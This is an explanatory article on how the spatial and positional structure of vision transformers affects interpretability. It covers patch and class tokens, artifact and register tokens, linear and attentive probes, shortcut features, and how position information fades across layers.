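# How spatial and positional structure shapes what interpretability can find in vision transformers

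## Patches, positions and the single vector for the whole image

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and carries one vector, a list of numbers, for each patch through all of its layers. It usually also produces a single vector that summarises the whole image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which is now the basis of many image classifiers and many models that match pictures to text.

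Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how they lead to its output. The patch vectors of a vision transformer seem to make this easier, because a researcher can compute a quantity for each patch and display the results as a map over the image. The map may reveal something that the summary vector hides, for instance that a classifier's evidence for "horse" is in the patches showing a photographer's watermark. It may also mislead, because the network can store information about the whole image at a patch position unrelated to that information. Following one image through the network shows how both can happen.

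### One image through a ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the vision transformer, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The same learned matrix converts each patch into a vector called a patch token, which also has 768 numbers. (The two counts match only by coincidence; the "Large" size uses 1,024 numbers per token.) The model then adds another vector, the class token, written [CLS], to the front of the sequence. The class token starts with the same learned values for every image and does not correspond to any patch.

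So far nothing in the 197 vectors records where a patch came from, so the model adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector that differs for each place in the sequence. Without it, shuffling the patches would leave the summary unchanged, and the network would treat the image as what Dosovitskiy and colleagues call a "bag of patches". They trained a model without position embeddings to test their effect. A linear classifier fitted on its output with five labelled images per class reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, against 64.2% with ordinary position embeddings. They consider this gap large, but the result also shows how accurate a classifier can be using only the contents of the patches. Accuracy was almost the same whether the embeddings numbered the patches in reading order or gave them row and column coordinates. Even with plain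 numbering, the model learned the grid during training, producing similar embeddings for neighbouring patches and for patches in the same row or column.

The tokens now pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

In the attention step, learned matrices turn each token *i* into three shorter vectors: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together give a score, the sum of the products of their coordinates divided by a constant:

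*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the query vector.

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ), and the output for token *i* is the weighted sum of value vectors, Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. With four tokens and scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.096, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.711, so the fourth token supplies most of the output. ViT-B/16 runs this calculation 12 times in parallel in every layer. Each run, or "head", has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers, and a final matrix combines the results. An attention map shows the weights the class token gives to the 196 patches, laid out on the grid.

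The layer adds the result to the token and does not overwrite it. This is the residual connection. The MLP follows the same rule: it expands the token to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it on. With *z* for the tokens and LN for a rescaling of each token called layer normalisation, one layer is

*z*′ = *z* + Attention(LN(*z*)), then *z*″ = *z*′ + MLP(LN(*z*′)).

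At the end of the network, a patch token is its starting value plus 24 additions. Twelve of these come directly from attention and may contain information from any of the 197 tokens.

### From 196 vectors to one

In the original design, the final state of the class token summarizes the image. A model can instead drop the class token and average the patch tokens into a pooled feature. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results from averaging, but they traced the problem to the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), and both methods worked about equally well once they adjusted it. A third option is attention pooling, in which a small extra attention layer at the end computes a weighted combination of the patch tokens. With any of these methods, the image-level vector of a ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers, while the patch tokens together have 150,528, as many as the input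 image.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, point out that the residual connection carries forward what the class token gathered in earlier layers, none of which appears in the last layer's attention map. Because attention outputs are weighted sums, people often think of the class token as a weighted average of patch contents, with the attention map showing the weights. Lappe and Giese call this the "patch integration assumption".

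### How the main model families learn

The architecture leaves open what the vectors will contain, and this depends largely on the training task.

Label-supervised models learn to predict the category that people assigned to each image. The usual example is DeiT-III, a recipe for training plain vision transformers on ImageNet. Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) developed it to see how well training on labels alone could compete with newer methods.

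Text-supervised models learn from images and the text that accompanies them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pairs collected from the internet. In each batch of *N* pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the *N* matching images and texts and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* wrong combinations. OpenCLIP is an open-source reproduction of CLIP. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model of the same name, which instead learns to classify each combination of image and text separately as matching or not. It is also trained to produce captions and descriptions of image regions.

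Self-supervised models are trained without labels or text. In DINO, a "student" network receives one crop of an image, a "teacher" network receives another, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier ones. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that the model's features contain explicit information about the outlines of objects, and their attention maps did much to popularize such maps. *DINOv2* (2023) adds a patch-level task in which some patches are hidden from the student, which must match the teacher's output at those positions. Without this task, the overlap between predicted and true regions on a segmentation benchmark fell from 47.1% to 44.2%. DINOv3 enlarges the model to 6.7 billion parameters and replaces learned position embeddings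 with rotary ones, which act inside the attention step and depend on the relative position of two patches.

When interpreting patch tokens, it matters which tokens the training objective acts on. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* that most methods apply the objective only to the class token.

| Model | Training signal | Image-level vector | Objective acting directly on patch tokens |
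|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Category labels | Class token | None |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP | Matching text | Class token | None |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching text, captions, region descriptions | Attention pooling | Captioning and region tasks; hidden patches in the last 20% of training |
| DINO | Agreement between crops | Class token | None |
| DINOv2 | Agreement between crops, hidden patches | Class token | Hidden patches |
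| DINOv3 | Agreement between crops, hidden patches | Class token | Hidden patches; later also similarities between patches |

In the rows marked "None", training shapes patch tokens only through their effect on the class token. The objective doesn't penalize a patch token for holding information about something other than its own patch if that is what best serves the class token.

Good performance on a patch-level task such as segmentation does not necessarily show that a patch token preserves the contents of its patch. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) observed that classification kept improving through long training runs, while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period, the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the pairwise similarities between an image's patch tokens close to those in an earlier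 version of the model. This protects the relations between patches but not necessarily their contents, since rotating all the vectors together leaves their similarities unchanged. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that anchoring had limited and mixed effects on how well a patch's appearance could be recovered from its token in a Base-size model, but improved recovery in the deep layers of a Large one.

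### Norms, linear probes and shortcut features

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Each token has one norm, so the norms of the patch tokens form a simple map of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that most patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had norms below 100 and a small group had norms above 150.

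A linear probe tests whether a vector contains certain information. Researchers freeze the trained model, collect its vectors for many images and fit a linear model that predicts, say, the object category or the row and column of the patch. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates is enough to recover the information, but not that the model uses that information.

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define it as a feature that helps on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically. In one of their examples, a pneumonia detector had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this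 with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Shortcuts differ in how much of the image they occupy. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a small one, a watermark in Chinese characters that appears on many ImageNet photographs of cartons. A widely used classifier (an older, convolutional network) relied on it to predict "carton". *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) lists larger ones, including pasture as a cue for cows and differences in patient positioning between medical databases. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) added one shortcut of each kind to small photographs, using a line of three coloured pixels in the upper left corner and a faint noise pattern over the whole picture.

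### What averaging hides

Suppose that one direction in the token vectors responds to watermarks, so that every token has a value on a "watermark" feature. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, are one way to look for such features.) Take two images of four patches each:

- Image A, a stamp in one corner: (0, 0, 0, 8), mean 2
- Image B, a faint pattern everywhere: (2, 2, 2, 2), mean 2

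The pooled vectors of A and B are identical on this feature, but the patch values differ, with a maximum of 8 in one image and 2 in the other. Moving the stamp to another corner would not change the mean either. The difference between the images matters to someone looking for a shortcut, because they can crop or paint over a stamp but not a pattern that covers the whole image.

Weighting the patches unequally only changes which images produce the same pooled value. With the attention weights from the earlier example, 0.096 for three patches and 0.711 for the fourth, image A gives about 5.7 and image B still gives 2. A third image with that same value of about 5.7 on every patch would now match A. A real image-level vector has hundreds of other coordinates, and a network could in principle use one of them to record that a signal is concentrated in one spot, but an investigator who looks at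 a single pooled feature cannot rely on that.

### Where a signal sits and which pixels caused it

We can use the patch values to decide between A and B only if a patch token describes its own patch. This is a reasonable first guess, because the token begins as a transformation of that patch's pixels and the residual connection carries this starting value forward.

The architecture does not guarantee that a patch token mainly represents its own patch. A single attention layer can carry information from one corner of the image to the opposite one, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance that attention spans and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads attended across long distances.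 In DINOv2, Marouani and colleagues found that the attention step makes patch tokens markedly more similar to the class token. The high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found, known as artifact tokens, are an extreme case. They have lost much of their local content and carry information about the whole image, so later models often include register tokens, extra inputs tied to no location, to hold that information instead.

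Suppose the first of image A's four patches is plain sky, and its token has the attention scores 0, 0, 0 and 2 from before. If the value vectors pass the watermark feature on unchanged, the sky token has a value of 0 + 0.711 × 8, or about 5.7, on that feature after one layer. A map of the feature then lights up over the sky, where the signal is stored, even though the pixels of the fourth patch caused it.

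Tracing attention backwards helps only partly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made their attention maps by averaging the weights over the heads and multiplying them through all the layers, which accounts for the mixing between tokens but not for what the value vectors and MLPs do with the content. A more direct test is to change something and run the model again. Painting over the stamp in the corner removes the watermark signal from the sky token, while painting over the sky leaves the stamp available to the rest of the network. Overwriting the sky token halfway through the network tests whether later layers use what is stored there. This could change the classifier's answer a great deal, even though the sky pixels had nothing to do with the watermark. Someone who assumed the map showed where the watermark was, and cropped the sky out of the training photographs, would leave the stamp in place.

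## Linear probes: what a patch token, an artifact token and the class token each carry

If the token for a patch of sky stores information about a watermark elsewhere in the image, a linear probe should be able to read the watermark from that token but have trouble reading the sky. Researchers have probed class tokens, ordinary patch tokens and high-norm artifact tokens for both image-level and local information. For image-level information, the probes usually predict the image's category. For local information, they predict the patch's own position and pixels.

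### One token in place of the whole image

Darcet and colleagues ran each image through DINOv2-g, the largest model of its family, and kept a single patch token. They picked it at random, either from the tokens with a norm above 150 or from the rest. A logistic regression classifier then predicted the category from that one vector. They did the same with the class token, on 14 datasets in all. Seven of them show the range of results (accuracy in %):

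| Dataset | Labels | Class token | Ordinary patch token | Artifact token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 general categories | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Places205 | Types of scene | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| SUN | Types of scene | 78.6 | 37.7 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 broad categories | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Aircraft | 100 aircraft models | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Cars | 196 car types | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
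| CUB | 200 bird species | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |

An accuracy of 65.8% on ImageNet is high for one patch chosen at random. Attention may have brought in information from the rest of the image, or the patch's own pixels may be a clue to the category, as sky is to an airliner. The Aircraft dataset separates these explanations better, because a patch of sky does not show which model of airliner is in the image. Accuracy there drops to 17.1% for an ordinary patch token but is still 79.1% for an artifact token. Artifact tokens mostly lie over plain background, so their information about the aircraft must have come from elsewhere in the image.

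To test for local information, Darcet and colleagues trained one linear model to predict a token's position on the grid and another to reconstruct its patch. The position model was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of artifact tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 grid steps. The reconstruction error was 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for artifact tokens.

An accuracy of 22.8% is still far above the 0.4% expected by chance on a 16 by 16 grid. Some of it may come from guessing, since artifact tokens are more common in certain places, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. The reconstruction result is stronger than it looks, because artifact tokens tend to occur on patches that resemble their neighbours, and plain patches should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

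Darcet and colleagues also compared models they had trained with and without register tokens. On Aircraft, an artifact token scored 73.3% in the model without registers, and the register scored 71.1% in a model with one. Ordinary patch tokens scored 15.5% without registers and 14.5% with one. Their position accuracy was nearly the same with four registers (65.8%) as with none (66.3%). The register seems to take over the information that artifact tokens held and leave the other patch tokens as they were.

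### The same test on other models

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the single-token test on several models. They used 200,000 ImageNet images and counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as artifact tokens. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, probed DINOv2-L, the next size down from the giant model, and used the centre patch of each image as the ordinary patch. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in %.

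| Study | Model | Class token | Ordinary patch token | Artifact token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2-g | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINOv2-g | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2-L | 85.6 | 73.3 (centre) | 84.5 |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINOv2-S | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DeiT-III-M | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
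| Baxevanakis and colleagues | OpenCLIP-B | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |

DINOv2-S is a control because it has no real artifact tokens. Its top 2% are just the longest ordinary tokens, and they predict the category barely better than the others. In the other models, the artifact token predicts the category clearly better than an ordinary token, except in the original ImageNet test, where it is only 3.2 points ahead. Jiang and colleagues also probed a register from a version of DINOv2-L trained with registers, which reached 83.1%. When they instead added a register after training and moved the artifact activations into it, that register reached 84.5%, the same as the artifact token.

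The loss of local information is less uniform across models. In DINOv2-g, Baxevanakis and colleagues could read the exact position from 45.5% of ordinary tokens but only 7.6% of artifact tokens. The two rates were close in DeiT-III-M (7.5% and 7.1%), and in OpenCLIP-B the rate was slightly higher for artifact tokens (8.2%) than for ordinary ones (6.8%). However, the average error for artifact tokens in OpenCLIP-B was 6.38 grid steps, compared with 3.87 for ordinary tokens and 5.35 for always guessing the centre of the image. Ordinary tokens in these two models carry so little information about their position at the output that artifact tokens can't carry much less. Pixel reconstruction gave a more consistent result, with a larger error for artifact tokens in all four models.

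Artifact tokens' advantage in classification does not extend to every kind of vision transformer. Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested two hierarchical designs, which progressively merge patches. Artifact tokens predicted the category slightly better than ordinary ones in Swin-S (76.2% against 74.1%) but worse in PVT-b2 (63.5% against 69.3%).

### Why an artifact token scores 69.0% in one study and 84.5% in another

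In linear probes on ImageNet, the class tokens of DINOv2-g and DINOv2-L score within half a point of each other, but their artifact tokens score 15.5 points apart. An artifact token that scores 69.0% would be a partial summary of the image, while one that scores 84.5% would be nearly as informative about the category as the class token.

The models may really differ. Baxevanakis and colleagues got 68.3% for DINOv2-g's artifact tokens with their own code, close to the original 69.0%. But their class token scored 4.4 points lower than the original, probably because they trained their classifier on 200,000 images instead of the full 1.28 million. The close match for artifact tokens could therefore be a coincidence.

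The choice of artifact token could also matter. About 2.4% of tokens in DINOv2-g have norms above 150, or roughly six in an image of 256 patches, and Darcet and colleagues drew one of these at random. If the six hold different parts of the image-level information, their classifier's input was more varied than it would have been with the largest-norm token every time. In their analysis of neurons in DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues chose the patch with the largest norm in the second-to-last layer, because norms drop in the last one. If they used the same rule for the probe, classification would have been easier than in Darcet and colleagues' test.

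The results on the other datasets suggest a third explanation, related to dataset size. In the original study, the artifact token is 17.0 points behind the class token on ImageNet and 11.3 points behind on Places205, the two largest datasets. On the other twelve, the gap never exceeds 8.2 points. Places205 and SUN both test scene classification, but the gap on SUN is 0.1 points. The two studies also nearly agree on the small datasets they share, with 99.3% and 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% and 92.8% on CIFAR-100.

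This pattern looks more like trouble fitting the classifier on large datasets than like missing information. Very large token norms can cause this, because a step size that suits ordinary tokens may be wrong for tokens with several times the norm. None of the three studies tests this explanation. A test would apply the same fitting procedure to both models, once with randomly chosen artifact tokens and once with the highest-norm ones. For now, the 69.0% figure is weak evidence that artifact tokens in DINOv2-g lack information about ImageNet categories.

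The two figures for ordinary patches, 65.8% and 73.3%, are easier to reconcile. Photographers tend to center the object, so a central patch shows it more often than a random patch does.

### How local an ordinary patch token stays

Two older studies differ on how much image-level information ordinary patch tokens hold. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared a vision transformer trained with a class token to one trained with average pooling, using a separate classifier for each token to measure how well that token alone predicts the image's category. In the higher layers, patch tokens predicted the category well in the average-pooled model and poorly in the class-token model. The study's explanation is that patch tokens in the class-token model still describe their own location. A comparison of each token with the input patches at every position supports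 this, because tokens matched their own patches less clearly in the average-pooled model.

This is plausible because, with average pooling, the classifier reads every patch token directly, so training rewards each one for encoding the category, which a class-token objective does not do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that both designs classify about equally well, so a model's accuracy does not indicate how local its patch tokens are.

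*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) instead concluded that earlier layers preserve spatial information, while the last layer acts like a learned average pooling that leaves all tokens with "roughly identical information". Single patch tokens from the last layer classified 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on average, and the best patch position reached 80.16%.

Newer probes suggest that what a patch token carries depends on the training task. In DeiT-III-M, which learns from labels through its class token, linear probes on an ordinary patch token predict the image's category with 69.2% accuracy and the token's position with 7.5%. In DINOv2-g, which has an additional objective on the patch tokens, the accuracies are 50.0% for category and 45.5% for position, on a finer grid. A map of the final patch tokens is therefore more likely to describe separate places in the image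 in DINOv2 than in a label-supervised model.

### Combining the class token, the patch mean and the registers

An artifact token or register may hold a lot of information and still add nothing to the class token. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 models with four registers. They joined different vectors end to end and trained a linear classifier on the result (ImageNet accuracy in %):

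| Input to the classifier | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token + patch mean | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| Class token + patch mean + registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| Patch mean + registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding the registers triples the length of the input and changes accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction. With 50,000 validation images, each figure has a statistical error of about 0.16 points, so these changes could be noise. Replacing the class token with the registers lowers accuracy by 0.7 points in the small model, 1.6 in the base model and almost nothing in the large one. For ImageNet categories, the registers therefore mostly duplicate the information in the class token and the patch mean.

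These combinations all include the patch mean, so they do not show how the mean compares with the class token alone. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports separate accuracies for DINOv2-L of 84.1% for the patch mean and 85.4% for the class token. Both vectors have 1,024 numbers, so this is the fairest comparison between the patch tokens and the class token. A single ordinary token is far less accurate than the class token, but averaging all the patch tokens combines their weak evidence and nearly matches it.

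### Attentive probes

An attentive probe learns which patch tokens to read while the model itself stays frozen, so it need not dilute a signal in a few patches as an average does. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions and proposes a simple one. It learns *M* query vectors *u*₁ to *u*_M. A softmax over the products *u*ₘ · *x*ᵢ gives the weights *a*ₘᵢ with which query *m* reads the patch tokens, and its output is *y*ₘ = *W*ₘ Σᵢ *a*ₘᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *W*ₘ is a learned matrix that shortens the vector. A linear classifier then reads all the outputs together. With the default of 32 queries, ImageNet accuracy compares as follows (in %):

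| Model | Linear probe on the image-level vector | Attentive probe on the patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| CLIP-L | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| SigLIP 2-L | 85.2 (patch mean) | 87.0 |
| MAE-B | 67.7 | 75.6 |

MAE (masked autoencoder) learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, and no part of its objective acts on an image-level vector. Its patch tokens contain much more information about the category than a probe can easily read from its class token. DINOv2 and DINOv3 train the class token to describe the whole image, and their patch tokens improve on it by at most half a point.

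An attentive probe has more parameters than a linear one, which could explain part of its advantage. Two control experiments on MAE-B tested this. Adding a learned matrix to the plain average raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. Using a single learned query instead, which adds fewer than 800 parameters to the classifier, reached 71.7%. Most of the five-point gain over the plain average therefore comes from selecting which patches to read.

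ImageNet hides much of the difference for DINOv2, because its class token already does so well there. Lowe and colleagues tested DINOv2-L on other tasks too, with an attentive probe that also receives the class token and includes a small non-linear network (accuracy in %):

| Task | Patch mean | Class token | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| iNaturalist 2021 (species) | 76.3 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
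| Structured tasks (counting, orientation and similar) | 42.5 | 37.7 | 57.0 |

On the structured tasks, DINOv2-L's attentive probe is 19.3 points ahead of its class token, and even the patch mean is almost five points ahead. MAE-L's class token is ten points behind DINOv2-L's on ImageNet but does better on the structured tasks, reaching 44.7%. DINOv2-L's class token seems to have kept the information that identifies the main object and lost some of the information about layout. Some of the 19.3 points may come from the non-linear network, which this comparison does not control for.

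Image-level vectors from different models can perform similarly on ImageNet but very differently on other datasets. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) applies one linear-probing procedure to several Base-size models. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 score 83.6% and 82.0% on ImageNet, but 82.0% and 62.8% on Aircraft. Investigators therefore have to measure how much the image-level vector leaves out for the kind of feature they are looking for, and a small shortcut feature is more like an aircraft's markings than an ImageNet category.

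### Tasks that need the map

Semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel. The standard linear probe applies the same classifier to each patch token, so replacing the patch tokens with a single image-level vector would give every patch the same label. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over categories.

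A model can score higher than another on image-level probes and lower on segmentation. Lowe and colleagues compare Bootleg, their self-supervised method, with CAPI, which also learns by predicting hidden patches. The large Bootleg model scores higher on image-level linear probes (79.1% against 77.6% on ImageNet and 61.2% against 47.6% on iNaturalist), but CAPI scores higher on ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark (38.9 against 34.7 mIoU). CAPI's smaller patches give it about 30% more tokens, which probably helps but is unlikely to explain the reversal. DINOv2-L leads both kinds of test, with 85.4% on ImageNet and 43.4 mIoU on ADE20K.

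A change to a single model can also improve segmentation while lowering classification accuracy. Marouani and colleagues gave the class token and the patch tokens of a DINOv2 model separate normalisation layers. Average segmentation rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%.

Depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from the camera, isolates the information in the patch tokens less well. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) describes the standard DINOv2 procedure, in which the probe receives each patch token together with the class token, from four layers, so a better depth score may come from either. The segmentation probe in the same study receives only patch tokens.

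### What a probe score leaves open

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Suppose a token has two coordinates, one for position and one for category, and the next layer multiplies position by 0 and category by 1. A linear probe recovers the position perfectly, yet changing that coordinate would not affect the model's output. Real networks have many more coordinates, but the problem is the same.

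A probe can detect information that the model does not use. This problem is especially serious for the final patch tokens, which most of these studies probe. In a model with a class token, the last attention step uses the patch tokens as they were before the last layer, so their final versions cannot influence the class token. If a probe finds a watermark in a final patch token, the model may have used the watermark at an earlier layer or not at all. Overwriting the token at the earlier layer would tell these cases apart.

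A low linear probe score doesn't prove that a layer lacks the information being probed for. In *Attention, Please!*, a linear probe on the sixth layer of MAE-B reached 45.8% on ImageNet, while an attentive probe on the same layer reached 69.6%. Judging the layer by the linear probe alone would have underestimated what it contains.

A whole map also has an advantage over a single token because more tokens can improve accuracy even if none of them contains spatial detail. If the predictions from 196 tokens were each correct 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of one another, a majority vote would be correct more than 99% of the time. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller.

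*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reduces this problem with a single-query probe that returns a weighted sum of the unmodified patch tokens. The result has the same number of dimensions as the plain average. As an upper limit, the paper also reports an average of only the tokens that overlap the target region marked by annotators. Comparing the three shows how much selecting the right patches helps when the vector's size is fixed.

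Shuffling the patch tokens changes neither their weights nor their sum in an attentive probe, so the probe can use location only if the tokens themselves contain it. Even if an attentive probe wins a fair comparison, then, the result does not show that the arrangement of the patches matters. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a probe that depends on order. It learns a sequence in which to read the patches and gives each place in the sequence a fixed influence. On ImageNet with MAE, it reached 70.33% accuracy, 5.55 points more than the best fixed reading order. In their tests on birds and cars, DINOv2 relied mainly on its class token.

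An attentive probe also produces an attention map, which can look like an explanation of the model. *Attention, Please!* tested these maps by replacing the weights of one query or head at a time with equal weights for all patches. Accuracy fell most when the replaced weights had been concentrated on the labelled object, so the probe does benefit from reading tokens there. But like any map of patch tokens, the map shows the position of each token, which may not be where the token's information came from. If a probe read a corner watermark from a token on a horse's flank, the map would highlight the horse.

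## How long location survives inside the tokens

The position probes described so far read the tokens at the end of the network, where they recovered the exact grid position of fewer than half of the ordinary tokens in DINOv2-g. At the start, every token contains its position because the model has just added a position embedding to it. In later layers, whatever remains of that signal is in the same vector as the patch's content. A method that groups similar tokens can therefore group them by position, and the result may look like a grouping by meaning.

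### From 256 places to two coordinates

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, tested how well a token's position can be recovered at each of the 12 layers of DINOv2-B, using a version with four registers and 256 patch tokens per image. They collected tokens from a million ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's place in the sequence. Up to about layer 8, the classifiers recovered a patch's exact row and column almost perfectly. Accuracy on patch tokens then collapsed, although the last layer's classifier could still identify the class token and the registers.

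The classifier has one weight vector for each position. Fel and colleagues measured how many independent directions these vectors span, counting weak directions less than strong ones. The number falls steadily with depth to about two. The early layers have a nearly separate code for each position, which Fel and colleagues compare to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at one spot. The late layers have one direction for horizontal position and one for vertical.

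A small error in a two-coordinate position code can make neighboring columns indistinguishable while leaving left and right easy to tell apart. For example, if the horizontal coordinate runs from 0 to 1 over 16 columns, column 8 has the value 0.47 and column 9 has 0.53, so an error of 0.04 is enough to confuse them.

This explains why two ways of measuring position disagree. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) predicted each patch's coordinates instead of its exact cell, and found that the coordinates stay about equally readable through all of DINOv2's layers. At the output of DINOv2-S, a linear model predicted 86% of the variation in the coordinates (R² = 0.86). On a 16 by 16 grid, that would mean a typical error of about 1.7 patches along each axis, so the predicted position would usually miss the exact patch but fall in the right part of the image.

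Training affects how long position lasts. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DINOv2-B with a ViT-B/16 trained on labels. Exact-position accuracy falls from near 100% to about 20% in both (chance is about 0.5%), but it falls sooner in the label-supervised model. The paper also plots the average token at each position over 5,000 images. In DINOv2, these averages form a flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the label-supervised model, the sheet has shrunk almost to a line by layer 5, so it can barely represent two coordinates.

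Besides the position embedding, these averages include whatever photographs usually show at each position, such as sky at the top and an object in the middle.

### Measuring position without the sky

To avoid this problem, Pawlowsky and colleagues used 100 electron microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which look much the same everywhere. They fitted the linear model on about 2.5% of the patches in an image and tested it on the rest.

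| Model | Training signal | R² for patch coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S+ | Agreement between crops, hidden patches | 0.97 |
| DINOv2-S | Agreement between crops, hidden patches | 0.86 |
| MAE-B | Pixels of hidden patches | 0.79 |
| DINO-B | Agreement between crops | 0.71 |
| DeiT-B | Category labels | 0.21 |
| CLIP-B | Matching text | 0.12 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 0.07 |

The original DINO scores 0.71 without a hidden-patch task, so location can survive even when the model doesn't have to keep track of where a hidden patch is in order to predict it. Pawlowsky and colleagues leave the cause open.

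Part of each score comes from fitting the probe to a single image. A DINOv2 probe trained on one micrograph had an R² of 0.80 there, but 0.59 on another micrograph and 0.49 on photographs of everyday textures. Most of the position code is therefore the same from image to image. Some output channels are almost pure gradients across the frame, whatever the image shows.

DINOv3's high score is surprising because its rotary position embeddings depend only on the relative position of two patches. But when Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to turn fixed random input into grid coordinates, it succeeded with both rotary and learned embeddings. DINOv3 applies its position embeddings in every layer, whereas DINOv2 adds its own only once, at the start. This may be why DINOv3's individual channels become more positional with depth while DINOv2's become less so. *AutoRASOR* (2026),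 which describes a system for operating electron microscopes, shows the same trend in DINOv3. In its average over 45 micrographs, edge patches resemble other edge patches and central patches resemble other central patches, and the resemblance is stronger in later layers.

### What the coloured maps show

Papers on self-supervised models often include recoloured photographs in which a dog's head is one colour, its body another and the grass a third. Readers tend to take them as evidence that the model has discovered objects and their parts. The colours come from principal component analysis (PCA):

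1. Take the final patch tokens of one image and subtract their average from each.
2. Find the direction along which the tokens vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, then a third.
3. Record each token's coordinates along the three directions and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
4. Use the three numbers as amounts of red, green and blue, and paint each patch with its colour.

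PCA uses no labels, so a match between colours and object outlines reflects something in the tokens. But PCA shows whatever varies most among the image's tokens, which may not be content, and the map can miss a lower-variance feature that the tokens still contain. If PCA is computed separately for each image, the same colour can mean different things in different images.

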